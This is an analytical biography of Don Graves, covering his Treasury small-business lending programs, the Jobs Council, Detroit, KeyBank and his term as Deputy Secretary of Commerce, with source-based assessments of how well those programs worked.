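# Don Graves: career from the US Treasury and KeyBank to Deputy Secretary of Commerce

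## Early career and the Treasury small-business programs, 1995–2014

Don Graves (Donet D. Graves Jr., born in Garfield Heights, Ohio, in 1970) is an American lawyer and official who served as US Deputy Secretary of Commerce from May 2021 to January 2025. Before that, he spent about four years at the Treasury, where he ran two small-business finance programs that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. He then advised Vice President Joe Biden and worked for KeyBank, a regional bank based in Cleveland. Much of this work concerned getting capital to businesses and places that banks tend to pass over. The Commerce post was broader, since the department also administers export controls and works on technical standards, including those for artificial intelligence.

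Graves's government titles carried different kinds of authority. A deputy assistant secretary runs one policy area inside a department, ranks one level below the assistant secretaries, and does not need Senate confirmation. A counselor advises a senior official, in this case the vice president, and usually has influence but no program or budget. A deputy secretary is a department's second-ranking official and needs Senate confirmation. At Commerce, the deputy secretary is also the chief operating officer.

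| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1995–1998 | Director of the Washington office, Organization for a New Equality; associate, Graves & Horton |
| 1999–2000 | Policy adviser, US Treasury |
| 2000–2005 | Director of strategic partnerships, then of public policy, Business Roundtable |
| 2005–2010 | Partner, Graves & Horton, later Graves, Horton, Askew & Johns |
| 2010–2014 | Deputy Assistant Secretary for Small Business, Community Development and Housing Policy, US Treasury |
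| To January 2017 | Counselor to Vice President Biden |
| 2017–2020 | KeyBank |
| 2021–2025 | Deputy Secretary of Commerce |

The dates up to 2014 come from the *Senate Commerce Committee Nominee Questionnaire, 117th Congress*, which Graves gave senators in 2021. Other accounts of his career date his first Treasury job to 1997 to 1999. While practicing law, he ran the Washington office of the Organization for a New Equality, a civil-rights group concerned with economic opportunity. He also spent five years at the Business Roundtable, which lobbies for the chief executives of large American companies. In February 2008, while a partner in the law firm, he testified about diversity in the financial industry to a House committee. His next job was the first of these to involve running a large public program, and from 2011 he ran President Obama's Jobs Council alongside it.

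### The Small Business Lending Fund

Obama signed the Small Business Jobs Act on September 27, 2010, and Graves's office took charge of two new Treasury programs. The larger was the Small Business Lending Fund (SBLF), which could invest up to $30 billion in small banks and nonprofit loan funds. Small firms had accounted for almost 60 percent of net job losses in the recession of 2007 to 2009, and loan officers had tightened their standards for these firms through late 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Small Business Lending Fund* (2020). Demand for loans had also dropped, and opponents of the fund argued that giving banks more capital would not do much if firms did not want to borrow. In surveys from 2008 through 2011, small-business owners named poor sales as their biggest problem.

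The fund supplied banks with capital, which absorbs their losses. Regulators expect a bank to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of its assets, weighted for risk, so a new dollar of capital can support several dollars of loans. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner put the figure at $8 to $10. A bank could apply if it had no more than $10 billion in assets at the end of 2009 and was not on the federal list of problem banks. Banks with up to $1 billion in assets could request up to 5 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and larger ones up to 3 percent. In return, most participating banks issued preferred stock to the Treasury and paid it a quarterly dividend.

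The dividend rate depended on how far a bank's small-business lending had risen above a baseline, its average over the four quarters to June 2010. These were the terms for ordinary corporations:

| Growth in small-business lending over baseline | Rate, first nine quarters | Yearly cost on $10 million | Rate from tenth quarter to year 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 1% | $100,000 | 1% |
| 7.5% to under 10% | 2% | $200,000 | 2% |
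| 5% to under 7.5% | 3% | $300,000 | 3% |
| 2.5% to under 5% | 4% | $400,000 | 4% |
| Under 2.5% | 5% | $500,000 | 5% |
| No increase | 5% | $500,000 | 7% |

A bank with $10 million from the Treasury initially paid between $100,000 and $500,000 a year, depending on its rate. If its lending had not grown after two years, it paid $700,000 a year. After four and a half years, every bank paid 9 percent, or $900,000 a year on $10 million, regardless of its lending record, which gave it a strong reason to repay the government. Nonprofit loan funds paid 2 percent for eight years and then 9 percent, with no reward for lending growth.

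The incentive could lead a bank to lend more. MidSouth Bancorp in Louisiana was paying 4.6 percent in March 2013, a few months before the rates locked. It ran a one-month loan campaign that spring, made 1,291 loans worth $54 million, and had qualified for the 1 percent rate by the end of June. The case comes from the Treasury Department's *Final Impact Report* (2016), for which officials chose success stories.

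Congress wrote the price schedule and the eligibility rules, so Graves was responsible only for deciding who got the money. Bank supervisors advised on each applicant's health, and a five-member investment committee voted on each application. As deputy assistant secretary throughout the investment period, Graves then gave final approval under authority delegated by the Under Secretary for Domestic Finance.

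### The hearing of May 19, 2011

Eight months after the signing, the fund had paid out nothing. The Treasury had first needed to agree with the bank regulators on how to vet applicants. It also had to write separate terms for four kinds of institution, partly because some cannot legally issue preferred stock. Graves went before the Senate Small Business Committee to explain. Senators of both parties pressed him, Kate Davidson reported in American Banker's *Lawmakers Say Treasury Too Slow to Release SBLF Money*. Ben Cardin, a Democrat, was disappointed by the delay. Olympia Snowe, the committee's senior Republican, thought the whole design was wrong.

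Graves replied that Congress had asked for speed and for prudence with taxpayers' money, and that the Treasury had to balance the two. He promised that banks would have the first money in June and that the Treasury would approve every eligible application by the September deadline. He kept the first promise, with the first investment closing on June 21. The last closed by September 27.

Snowe's sharper complaint was about the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the 2008 bailout, under which hundreds of small banks still owed the government money. Of the 702 banks that had applied to the new program by then, 285 were already in TARP, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Small-business lending stalled* (2011). She compared replacing TARP money with money from the new program to paying off one taxpayer-funded credit card with another. "This is not a program to assist CPP banks," Graves answered,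 referring to TARP's main investment scheme, the Capital Purchase Program. He said no bank could lower its rate without lending more to small businesses. He was right about the rate, but leaving TARP also freed a bank from limits on executive pay and from the warrants that came with the bailout money, whether or not it lent more.

Snowe also said the baseline was so low that banks would earn the discount simply because the economy was recovering. Graves conceded much of her point when he answered that those banks would not take part if the baseline were much higher. Both claims can be true, and the weakness they show is that terms generous enough to attract banks will also reward some lending that would have happened anyway. However, the statute set the baseline, and Graves could not have changed it.

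Even on those terms, demand was low. The Treasury received applications from 926 institutions for $11.8 billion. It gave preliminary approval to 400 and closed deals with 332 of them, 281 banks and 51 loan funds, for just over $4.0 billion, about 13 percent of what Congress had authorized. American Banker's *Geithner Gets Earful over Small Business Lending Fund* reported that Geithner, before the same committee in October, blamed limited interest and weak applicants, about half of whom were not healthy enough to qualify. Snowe told him he should have known that from the start.

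### Bailout money and the lending figures

Her suspicion about TARP was largely correct about where the money went. Banks that had been in the bailout made up 137 of the 332 recipients and took $2.7 billion, two-thirds of the total. They used about $2.1 billion of it to pay off TARP, according to the bailout's special inspector general in *Statement of the Honorable Christy Romero* (Romero, 2013). The program, which had a $30 billion ceiling, therefore provided roughly $1.9 billion of new capital.

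Romero then compared how much each group had increased its small-business lending by September 2012. Former TARP banks had added $1.13 for each SBLF dollar, and the other banks $3.45. The 42 banks that received only enough to repay TARP had added 25 cents. Twenty-four former TARP banks had cut their small-business lending by $741 million while holding $501 million from the fund, whose sole purpose was to increase that lending.

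She blamed much of this on careless screening. Every applicant had to submit a lending plan, but the Treasury scored the plans on a 12-item checklist that gave a bank's use of media outlets the same weight as its emphasis on small-business lending. Neither the Treasury nor the regulators rejected any TARP bank because of its plan. The criticism could not have surprised Graves, because the Treasury's own inspector general had warned in May 2011, before any money went out, that nobody intended to check whether the plans were achievable, and that finding was public by the time of his Senate hearing.

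The Treasury's combative reply, dated March 28, 2013, is printed in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing volume and signed by a deputy assistant secretary, Graves's rank. The Treasury argued that Congress had required it to let TARP banks refinance, and that a 2 percent fee took away the benefit for any that failed to lend more. It said officials had turned down more than half of the TARP applicants and, in the sample Romero examined, had sent back over 30 percent of the successful banks' first lending plans as inadequate. It also called her comparison unfair, because refinancing banks had received little or no new capital and could hardly be expected to match banks that had.

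That last argument is sound, but if refinancing banks got little new capital, the fund's capital cannot explain much of their growth. That leaves only the cheaper dividend as a cause. The Treasury nevertheless counted those banks' growth, $3.6 billion by then, among the program's successes.

By June 2016, the fund's participants had raised their small-business lending $18.7 billion above baseline, and 85 percent of them had reached the 10 percent growth that earned the best rate. The gains were uneven. ServisFirst, an Alabama bank that received $40 million, accounts for over $1 billion of the increase, while Western Alliance of Phoenix, which received the largest investment at $141 million, added $214 million. The Treasury Department conceded that it could not directly link the increases to the fund.

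Its best attempt to measure the fund's effect was a matched comparison of 184 SBLF banks with 184 others that resembled them on the traits that predict joining the program. By September 2015, business lending had grown 91.6 percent at the median SBLF bank, compared with 56.4 percent in the matched group. If the comparison is taken at face value, the fund added 35 percentage points of growth, and about three-fifths of the SBLF banks' growth would have happened without it.

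Another reason to lower the estimate is that SBLF banks also outgrew their matches in every other kind of lending, by 22.5 points, though the dividend discount did not reward that growth. Some of it may come from the extra capital, which supports all loans alike. But some of it probably arose because the banks that signed up were already planning to expand, and matching on observable traits cannot fully correct for such plans. The fund very likely raised small-business lending by well under $18.7 billion. Graves's share of the credit is smaller still, since he left in 2014 and Milano (2021), a later holder of the same post, told the Senate that she too had overseen both programs.

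### State credit programs and the CDFI Fund

The second program, the State Small Business Credit Initiative (SSBCI), gave states $1.5 billion and let them choose how to use it. A state could guarantee or buy a share of bank loans, put up collateral for a borrower who lacked it, add to a lender's reserve against losses, or invest in young companies through a venture fund. A formula divided the money among 57 participants: 47 states, the District of Columbia, five territories, and four municipal applicants from the three states that did not participate.

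The Treasury paid each participant in three installments and released each new one only when the previous one was in use. This protected the money but slowed its distribution. *State Small Business Credit Initiative* (Dilger, Driessen and Levin, 2022), a Congressional Research Service study, reports that officials expected to send out $859 million in fiscal 2012 but sent $187 million. By the end of fiscal 2014, the year Graves left, the Treasury had sent out about $1.15 billion.

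Participants were supposed to generate $10 of new financing for every federal dollar. By the end of 2016 they had reached $8.95, close to the target, although the ratio presumably includes some private money that the same firms would have raised anyway. By then the program had supported more than 21,000 loans and investments worth $10.7 billion, over 80 percent of them in businesses with ten or fewer full-time employees.

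The Treasury also reported that the money had helped create or keep 240,669 jobs, based on what business owners said. Two-thirds of these were "retained" jobs, which an owner can count only by guessing what would have happened without the loan. Nobody compared the owners' answers with those of similar firms that got no help, so the figure cannot show how many jobs the program caused. National lending data would not settle the program's effect either, because the entire SSBCI came to about 0.24 percent of outstanding small-business loans in 2017. Dilger and colleagues considered any estimate of its effect likely to be more suggestive than definitive.

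Graves also oversaw the Community Development Financial Institutions (CDFI) Fund, an older Treasury body with its own director. It certifies CDFIs, lenders whose main mission is to serve people and places that ordinary banks underserve, and awards them money by competition. Its fiscal 2011 budget was $227 million, for uses such as affordable housing, community centers and small-business loans, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee hearing record (2014). Nonprofit loan funds needed CDFI certification to apply to the SBLF, and the 51 that succeeded received $104 million. Graves later told the Senate that he had developed strong controls for the CDFI Fund. His role was supervisory, so it would be a stretch to credit him with particular grants.

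In the same questionnaire, Graves wrote that the Treasury's inspector general and outside auditors had found the programs "managed appropriately and effectively." The evidence supports that claim on the safety of the SBLF's investments. In July 2012 the inspector general sent him an audit of 47 banks that the Treasury had funded in the last 60 days before the deadline. The inspector general concluded that officials had consistently approved banks likely to meet their obligations, but had reservations about four. By October 2016 only two of the 332 institutions had ever missed a payment, and the Treasury expected the fund to make taxpayers $51 million over its life.

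The statement is too generous as a verdict on all of the programs. Dilger and colleagues, summarizing the audits of the SSBCI, reported that states had mostly followed the law, with some compliance problems, but that the Treasury's oversight could have been better and the program lacked measures of whether it worked. By March 2013 the Treasury had also accepted 19 recommendations on the SBLF from its inspector general and three from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Accepting them reflects well on the office Graves ran, but the recommendations also show that auditors had found problems with the fund.

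## The Jobs Council, Detroit, Vice President Biden's office and KeyBank, 2011–2020

Graves had the final say over which banks received money at the Treasury, but he had much less authority in his next four roles. He staffed an advisory council, coordinated other departments' grants in Detroit, advised a vice president and ran a bank's community programs. Each role depended largely on other people's decisions, so it is harder to say how much he contributed to the outcome.

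### The Jobs Council

Obama created the President's Council on Jobs and Competitiveness on January 31, 2011, when unemployment was about 9 percent. It replaced the President's Economic Recovery Advisory Board, which he had set up in February 2009 under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The order that created the council also revoked the one that created the board, though some accounts treat the two as one body under a new name. Graves's post was with the council.

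*Executive Order 13564* limited the council to giving advice. Its members had to come from outside the federal government and served without pay. The Treasury paid the council's costs and could lend it staff. The council would close after two years unless Obama extended it. Obama chose Jeffrey Immelt, chief executive of General Electric, as chair. Most of the other members were also executives, including AOL co-founder Steve Case, but Richard Trumka, president of the AFL-CIO labor federation, had a seat too.

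As a Treasury official, Graves could not be a member of the council, so he had no vote on its recommendations. As executive director, he led the staff work, including sessions around the country where council members and officials heard from business owners. *The Deputy of Small Business*, the California small-business association CAMEO's account of a speech he gave in 2011, shows how little he could promise. When a woman in the audience complained about duplicate reporting on her three federal grants, Graves replied that the council wanted to simplify grant paperwork, but the council's own list of recommendations contains no such proposal.

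Another official, John Oxtoby of the Treasury, was the council's designated federal officer and called its meetings, according to the Treasury Department's *Open Meeting of the President's Council on Jobs and Competitiveness* (2012). Jeffrey Zients, deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget, and Lisa Brown, who ran a government-reform initiative, led the work of carrying out the council's recommendations.

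### What the council recommended and what came of it

The council made more than 60 proposals in three rounds. In June 2011 it suggested quick measures, such as faster tourist visas and construction permits. In October it proposed measures that might create jobs over two to five years, and asked Congress to explore a national infrastructure bank, which would draw private money into public works. The final round, in *Road Map to Renewal* (2012), dealt with long-term competitiveness. It called for a lower corporate tax rate, more research spending and changes to export controls that would help small manufacturers sell abroad.

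By then the government had acted on many of the earlier proposals:

| Recommendation | Government action by January 2012 |
|---|---|
| Speed up permits for large construction projects | Obama ordered faster reviews in August 2011. Agencies chose 14 projects and finished the reviews for three. |
| Review old rules at independent agencies | Obama asked for plans in July 2011, and 16 agencies submitted them. |
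| Process tourist visas faster | The State Department raised visa processing in China and Brazil by more than 30 percent in a year. |
| Pay small federal contractors sooner | More than 80 percent of agencies adopted a faster schedule. |
| Make buildings more energy-efficient | Companies and governments pledged nearly $4 billion in December 2011. |
| Attract more foreign investment | Obama created SelectUSA, a Commerce Department office, in June 2011 and later announced its expansion. |

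Some of this would probably have happened without the council. The council acknowledged in *Taking Action, Building Confidence* (2011) that the administration was already working on faster payments to contractors and a single website for small businesses. Obama had launched the buildings initiative in February 2011, four months before the council made its first recommendations. He created SelectUSA two days after receiving them, so officials had almost certainly been planning it already. The council could more plausibly claim credit for the order on permits, which it described as a direct response to its advice, although Obama said the order also built on earlier work.

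In *Remarks During a Meeting With the President's Council on Jobs and Competitiveness*, Obama (2012) said his administration had acted on 33 of 35 recommendations and completed 16. The 35 included only those the White House could carry out without legislation. The infrastructure bank needed Congress, which never created one. The administration assessed its own progress and counted a proposal as acted on once officials had started on it. Counting only completed recommendations lowers the figure from 94 percent to 46 percent.

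It is hard to say how many jobs any of this created. The council suggested in its October report that its proposals could produce millions over the following years, but acknowledged that such estimates vary widely and that changes in the wider economy can outweigh the effects of any targeted program. Unemployment had fallen to 7.8 percent by the time the council closed, but the economy had begun recovering before the council existed, and the measures in the table were small relative to the economy.

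The council also had critics on the left and the right. The Center for Effective Government's *Jobs Council Misses the Mark, Offers Unbalanced Proposals* objected that its ideas on regulation narrowly favored corporations. Republicans complained that Obama had made little use of it. He met with the council only four times, the last on January 17, 2012, more than a year before it closed. A spokesman for House Speaker John Boehner said Obama had treated it as "more of a nuisance than a vehicle to spur job creation," according to the Associated Press's *Obama To Let Jobs Council Expire* (2013). The council and the White House had clashed over taxes. Many members wanted to stop taxing the foreign profits of American companies, but others feared this would send jobs abroad.

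Obama let the council expire on January 31, 2013. His press secretary, Jay Carney, told reporters that it had always had a two-year charter and had not needed formal meetings to produce ideas (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jay Carney*, 2013). The charter did run for two years, but Obama could have renewed it. Immelt said there had been progress on 90 percent of the council's recommendations.

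Graves probably deserves some credit for the volume of work. Most of the council's 27 members had companies or unions to run, yet it held nearly two dozen public sessions and produced three sets of recommendations in its first year. He had no power to make Obama meet with the council or to get its proposals through Congress.

### The Miami forum on Black unemployment

Graves also had to defend the administration in public. On August 22, 2011, he represented the White House at a Congressional Black Caucus jobs forum in a packed church in Miami Gardens, Florida. Black unemployment was 15.9 percent, compared with 9.1 percent nationally. Obama had so far avoided policies aimed specifically at Black Americans and relied on measures for the whole economy, according to *White House Focuses More on Blacks' Economic Plight* (2011), a Washington Post story by Peter Wallsten and Krissah Thompson that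 ran in The Fiscal Times.

Graves told the audience that "certain communities" had suffered more than others. Maxine Waters, a California Democrat, cut him off. "Let me hear you say 'black,'" she said, and the crowd cheered. "Black, African American, Latino, these communities have been hard hit," Graves replied.

Laura Richardson, another California Democrat, then demanded that Graves personally take the caucus's jobs bills, more than 50 of them, into the Oval Office. Graves told her that she did not need to go through him to reach the president, but he eventually agreed, according to TheGrio's *Rough night for White House, Tea Party at CBC town hall* (2011). This annoyed Waters, who said she was 72 years old and might as well go home if she had to go through him. She had a point, since Graves could take messages to Obama but had no authority to make commitments for him.

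His one offer was that Obama would consider using executive action to carry out parts of the caucus's bills, which had stalled in the Republican-led House. Ideas under discussion included more aid for places with long-standing poverty and help for the long-term unemployed. Emanuel Cleaver, the caucus chairman, said both would mostly help minorities and welcomed the lack of an overt racial label on either.

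The Jobs Council's January 2012 list of recommendations also did not mention Black workers or any other racial group. The closest was probably a proposal to introduce investors to entrepreneurs from "neglected geographic areas." This wording may have been easier to defend politically, but it did not answer Waters, who wanted the White House to say openly that Black unemployment was a separate problem and to direct money at it.

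### Detroit

Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013 with about $18 billion in long-term debt. Some people in the city wanted a federal bailout, but the administration did not offer one. The bankruptcy court handled the debts, while federal officials looked for money in existing programs to pay for city services and demolitions.

On September 27, 2013, several senior officials went to Detroit to announce the results. They also named Graves to coordinate the public and private money, according to the Associated Press' *Feds offer broke Detroit $100M to fight blight* (2013). Gene Sperling, Obama's chief economic adviser, said the city would set the priorities. "Our job is to listen to all sectors of Detroit," he said (UPI, 2013).

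Officials described the package as worth more than $300 million. The day before the announcement, Spangler (2013), in *White House to announce $300M in aid Friday to make Detroit safer*, gave a breakdown of what they were expected to include:

| Purpose | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Clearing and redeveloping blighted property | $150 million |
| Buses and other public transit | $100 million |
| Hiring and equipping firefighters | $25 million |
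| Affordable housing | $10 million |

These items add up to $285 million. The blight money included $65 million from a standing federal grant program for cities and $25 million for a partnership with private funders to demolish empty commercial buildings. After the announcement, Michigan Public's *Feds promise to unlock millions in Detroit grant money* (2013) put the transit money at almost $140 million. That figure would bring the total to about $325 million if the two accounts otherwise count the same grants.

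Little of this was new federal money. Michigan Public reported that the city had already been granted most of the federal funds but could not use them because it had not met federal requirements, and that the total passed $300 million only with help from private foundations. The Bond Buyer's *Federal Officials Announce Funds, Support for Bankrupt Detroit* described most of the package as grants that had been "bottled up." Sperling acknowledged this, saying officials had searched the budget for money that had not gone out or had not gone to Detroit's top priorities, according to the Washington Post's *Detroit to receive federal grants* (2013). The problem dated back to at least the summer of 2011, when the White House announced a program to help Detroit make better use of its federal grants.

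Releasing old grants still helped residents, because the city had been unable to spend that money. The plan included $24 million for immediate bus repairs and security cameras. But the whole package was worth less than 2 percent of Detroit's long-term debt, and critics said it fell well short of a bailout.

Graves had no budget for Detroit. The departments that had awarded the grants still controlled them, so he had to persuade their officials and the city's to work together. He later told the Senate that he had coordinated "more than $300M in investments" there. That describes the job fairly, but readers could easily take it to mean that Washington had provided $300 million in new aid. Federal and local officials had spent months freeing the grants before the announcement, so his main task afterward was to see that the money got used. Detroit left bankruptcy in December 2014 under a court-approved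 plan to cut its debts, a separate process from the one Graves ran.

News reports in September 2013 still called Graves executive director of the Jobs Council, although the council had closed eight months earlier. The Detroit Regional Chamber's *Don Graves* describes the Detroit assignment as part of that role. He was also still a deputy assistant secretary at the Treasury.

### Biden's office and the Cancer Moonshot

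Graves joined Vice President Biden's staff in June 2014 as a counselor on domestic policy and economic issues. He kept working on Detroit's recovery in consultation with the federal team there, according to the Associated Press' *Obama point man on Detroit to join VP Biden's team* (2014). The Commerce Department's official biography, *Don Graves*, instead lists his titles as Deputy Assistant to the President and Domestic and Economic Policy Director for Biden, which suggest that he advised Biden on most domestic matters. The results of that advice are hard to trace because an adviser's work usually appears under someone else's name.

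In January 2016, Obama announced the Cancer Moonshot, a federal effort to speed up progress against cancer, and put Biden in charge. Graves told the Senate in 2021 that he had "led the development" of the Moonshot on Biden's behalf and coordinated the work of agencies, laboratories, research centers and companies.

In March 2016, however, Greg Simon became executive director of the task force that ran the Moonshot. The two roles are compatible if Graves helped set up the effort from Biden's office and Simon then took over daily management. Graves's word "development" fits that reading. His claim about coordination overlaps more with Simon's job, since the task force existed to get those same agencies and outside groups to cooperate. Some of the credit for coordination should go to Simon and his staff.

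Graves remained publicly involved, speaking in November 2016 at the Levine Cancer Institute in Charlotte, North Carolina. The caption on the institute's video called him "better known as the cancer czar," which overstated his position, because he was still a counselor and Simon still ran the task force. Congress authorized $1.8 billion over seven years for the Moonshot that December, a few weeks before Biden left office.

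### KeyBank

Graves joined KeyBank in 2017 and rose to executive vice president and head of corporate responsibility and community relations. His team managed the bank's $16.5 billion community benefits plan and its environmental work, and he oversaw two charitable foundations, according to a biography published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

A community benefits plan is a bank's public promise to lend, invest and donate in the places where it does business. Banks often make one when they want to buy a competitor. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators assess how well a bank serves its communities, including poorer neighborhoods, and consider that record when deciding whether to approve a merger. Community groups can object to the deal, so a bank has good reason to reach an agreement with them first.

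While buying First Niagara, a bank based in Buffalo, New York, KeyBank negotiated for months with community groups, including the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), which presses banks to lend more in neglected areas. In 2016 they announced a plan covering both banks' territories. Graves joined KeyBank the following year and had to carry out promises he had not negotiated.

The $16.5 billion in commitments is very different from $16.5 billion in grants, because a bank expects to get loans and investments back with a return. Some of the lending would presumably have happened without a plan. Graves's department could track the promises and press the rest of the bank to keep them, but other departments did the lending. He had more direct influence over charitable giving, through the two foundations.

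The best testimonial for Graves's work at KeyBank comes from NCRC, a coalition that had helped negotiate the bank's plan. In March 2021 it told senators in *Consumer, community and civil rights groups urge confirmation of Don Graves* (2021) that he had worked diligently to carry out the plan and had kept community organizations involved. Dozens of other groups signed the letter. NCRC was well placed to judge his work, but it was writing to support his nomination, and its letter gave no figures for how much KeyBank had lent or invested.

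In 2022 the coalition accused KeyBank of cutting back on home loans to Black borrowers between 2018 and 2021, a charge KeyBank disputed. Graves worked at the bank for more than half of that period, leaving in September 2020. He did not run the mortgage business, but his department was responsible for a plan to help communities that banks had neglected, and a fall in lending to Black borrowers would count against the plan's success. The coalition had praised Graves before this dispute, so its praise does not settle the matter.

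On April 8, 2020, Graves also submitted KeyBank's comments on a proposal to change how regulators assessed it and similar banks under the Community Reinvestment Act. When the Senate asked him about any efforts to influence legislation or public policy over the previous ten years, this was the only one he listed. He stressed that he had acted on behalf of his employer, so the letter is better evidence of the bank's position than of his own. At the time, he also served on the Advisory Committee on Economic Inclusion of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which published the letter.

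While at the bank, he wrote a 2018 essay on communities and economic growth for the Biden Foundation's website, and in 2020 he served on the committee that drafted the Democratic Party's platform. He resigned from KeyBank that September and worked as a counselor to Biden during the presidential campaign.

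## Senate confirmation and running the Commerce Department, 2021–2025

On January 20, 2021, his first day as president, Biden nominated Graves as deputy to Gina Raimondo, his choice for secretary of commerce. It was the most senior post Graves had held, but the law gives most of the department's powers to the secretary, and Raimondo could delegate them directly to the heads of its bureaus. The clearest example of his own work is in Puerto Rico, where Biden asked him to coordinate federal economic help.

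### Hearing and vote

Business and community groups supported Graves. Bradley (2021), writing to senators for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on March 9, praised his record of working with companies and expected him to be an ally of small and minority-owned firms. On the day the Senate confirmed him, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition called him a champion of community economic development and thanked the community organizations that had supported his nomination. The coalition noted that Biden had campaigned on doubling the budget of the department's Economic Development Administration, partly to connect underserved communities with federal aid.

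At the hearing on March 10, Graves said he would focus on recovery from the pandemic, on protecting infrastructure and national security, and on companies and countries that compete unfairly. He also said that his four-times-great-grandparents, who had been enslaved, later ran a horse-and-buggy taxi business on the site of the department's headquarters (Graves, 2021, *Testimony of Don Graves*).

Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair, wanted more exports, a new agreement on data transfers with Europe and better weather forecasting. She also worried that late results from the 2020 census would leave states too little time to redraw their electoral districts. Graves promised to listen to the department's career experts and "not allow politics to impact the accuracy and timeliness of the census," as The Census Project's *Deputy Secretary of Commerce Nominee Questioned About Census* (2021) reported.

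He also had to deal with his stock in KeyCorp, KeyBank's parent company. It is unclear what he owned, because Graves wrote in his questionnaire that he held restricted stock, which an employee cannot sell until certain conditions are met, and then that he owned no KeyCorp stock. He promised to sell any shares he was free to sell within 120 days of confirmation, and to give up any that were still restricted. Until then, he would stay out of matters that affected KeyCorp's finances, unless he got a waiver or qualified for an exemption. For a year after leaving the bank, he would also need permission to work on any matter in which KeyCorp was a party. That year ended in September 2021, four months after he took office.

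The Senate confirmed Graves on May 13 by 89 votes to 7, according to Senate Democrats' *Roll call vote*. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 191* shows that all seven opponents were Republicans, but 41 other Republicans voted for him. Raimondo swore him in the next day. He took the oath on a copy of the Thirteenth Amendment, signed by Abraham Lincoln, that Senator Charles Sumner had given to one of Graves's ancestors, according to the Commerce Department's *Don Graves Sworn-in As Deputy Secretary of Commerce*.

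### The exchange with Ted Cruz

At the confirmation hearing, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked Graves whether he agreed with the recommendations in the Jobs Council's 2012 report. Graves said he agreed in part and disagreed in part, without saying which parts. Cruz followed up with 46 written questions, most of which quoted the report line by line. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2021) includes the questions and answers.

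Graves answered the first by describing the council and adding that its recommendations "did not necessarily represent my personal views." He then gave the same three-sentence reply to the other 45.

Many of the questions were traps. The council had called for lower corporate taxes and more drilling on federal land, while Biden planned to raise the corporate rate from 21 to 28 percent. Graves could not agree with the council without contradicting the president who had nominated him, or disagree without disowning a report his own staff had worked on. But he gave the same reply when Cruz asked whether regulations have both costs and benefits, which hardly anyone disputes, and even when Cruz asked how he would protect American inventors from economic espionage, although he answered a similar question from Senator Marsha Blackburn directly.

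Graves had a fair point, because he had no vote on the council's recommendations. However, Cruz had also asked what part Graves played in shaping them, and he did not explain. In his questionnaire he had cited leading the council as a qualification for the Commerce job, so he was taking credit for running it while distancing himself from its conclusions. Both positions can be honest, but they make the report poor evidence of his views on taxes or energy, though it is good evidence of what he worked on.

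Graves used much the same defense when Cruz asked about the 2020 Democratic platform's positions on gasoline cars, the border, policing and marijuana. He replied that he had mainly helped to manage the drafting process, "rather than its content." This is less convincing, since he was one of the drafting committee's 15 members.

His first-person answers to senators are a better guide. He wrote that he personally opposed nationalizing commercial broadband networks and that a higher minimum wage would lift millions of people out of poverty. But Raimondo had already made the same commitment on a nationalized 5G network, and Graves introduced his view on wages by saying he would follow Biden's lead. These answers, and those he gave on AI, chips and export controls, show only what he was willing to defend as a member of the administration.

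### What the deputy secretary decides

Graves told Cruz that the law made the deputy secretary the department's chief operating officer, a role that included day-to-day management of its bureaus. *Title 31* of the U.S. Code is less specific. It makes the deputy head of every federal agency its chief operating officer, responsible for improving its management and performance. The work includes planning, measuring results, reviewing progress and working with officials such as the heads of finance, personnel and technology. The law does not give the deputy power to award grants or issue regulations.

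The phrase "day-to-day management" comes from the Commerce Department's standing order for the post, *Deputy Secretary of Commerce* (2011), which lists it among the duties the secretary may assign. The only specific power the order delegates is the secretary's seat on two boards, created in 1999, that guaranteed loans to steel, oil and gas companies. The deputy also becomes acting secretary when the secretary is absent or the job is vacant.

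The secretary and the bureau heads make most other decisions. By law, nearly all of the department's powers belong to the secretary, who delegates them directly to the heads of the main bureaus, according to the Commerce Department's *Mission and Organization of the Department of Commerce* (2012). The secretary can still make those decisions herself. An under secretary heads each of the bureaus that handle export controls, trade, patents, technical standards, and weather and oceans. The deputy supervises only the units that no other official supervises, plus two offices that report directly to him, one for contracts with small businesses and one for shared administrative services. A separate department order gives even the authority over general administration to an assistant secretary.

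Graves's influence depended heavily on what Raimondo asked him to do and how often she took his advice. The department's decisions during his term don't show what Graves himself decided unless a record names him.

One written question did concern the chief operating officer's job. Senator Jerry Moran asked how Graves would strengthen the department's own computer defenses after the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies, including Commerce. Graves replied with a passage about the national shortage of cybersecurity workers and the department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but gave no plan for the department's own networks. He had given Senator Roger Wicker the same passage word for word in answer to a broader question.

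Descriptions of the post give the budget Graves helped manage as about $11 billion, roughly what the department gets in an ordinary year. His speaker biography for the National Fair Housing Alliance gives $160 billion, with no breakdown. That is too large for a normal annual budget and most likely includes money that Congress approved during his term for the department to spend over many years, chiefly about $50 billion for semiconductors and $48 billion for broadband. Those two sums and four ordinary budgets total about $142 billion, and smaller programs could account for much of the rest. Helping to manage the department did not give Graves the power to decide who received the money.

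Graves also served on the Helsinki Commission, a US government body that monitors human rights and security in Europe, according to his Commerce Department biography.

### Coordinating federal help for Puerto Rico

Biden named Graves Puerto Rico Economic Growth Coordinator in April 2022, according to the Commerce Department's *Biden-Harris Administration puts Puerto Rico on the path to Economic Recovery*. The public announcement came on August 11, when Graves met Governor Pedro Pierluisi. Puerto Rico had gone through a $70 billion bankruptcy, lost more than 10 percent of its population between 2010 and 2020, and was still rebuilding from Hurricane Maria, which struck in 2017.

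Graves joined an effort already led by three of Biden's senior advisers, Susan Rice, Brian Deese and Julie Rodriguez, whose White House working group on Puerto Rico had been meeting since July 2021. He and Rodriguez chaired the group's main event, a meeting with Pierluisi and his cabinet on December 6, 2022, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Hosts Economic Dialogue with the Government of Puerto Rico* (2022).

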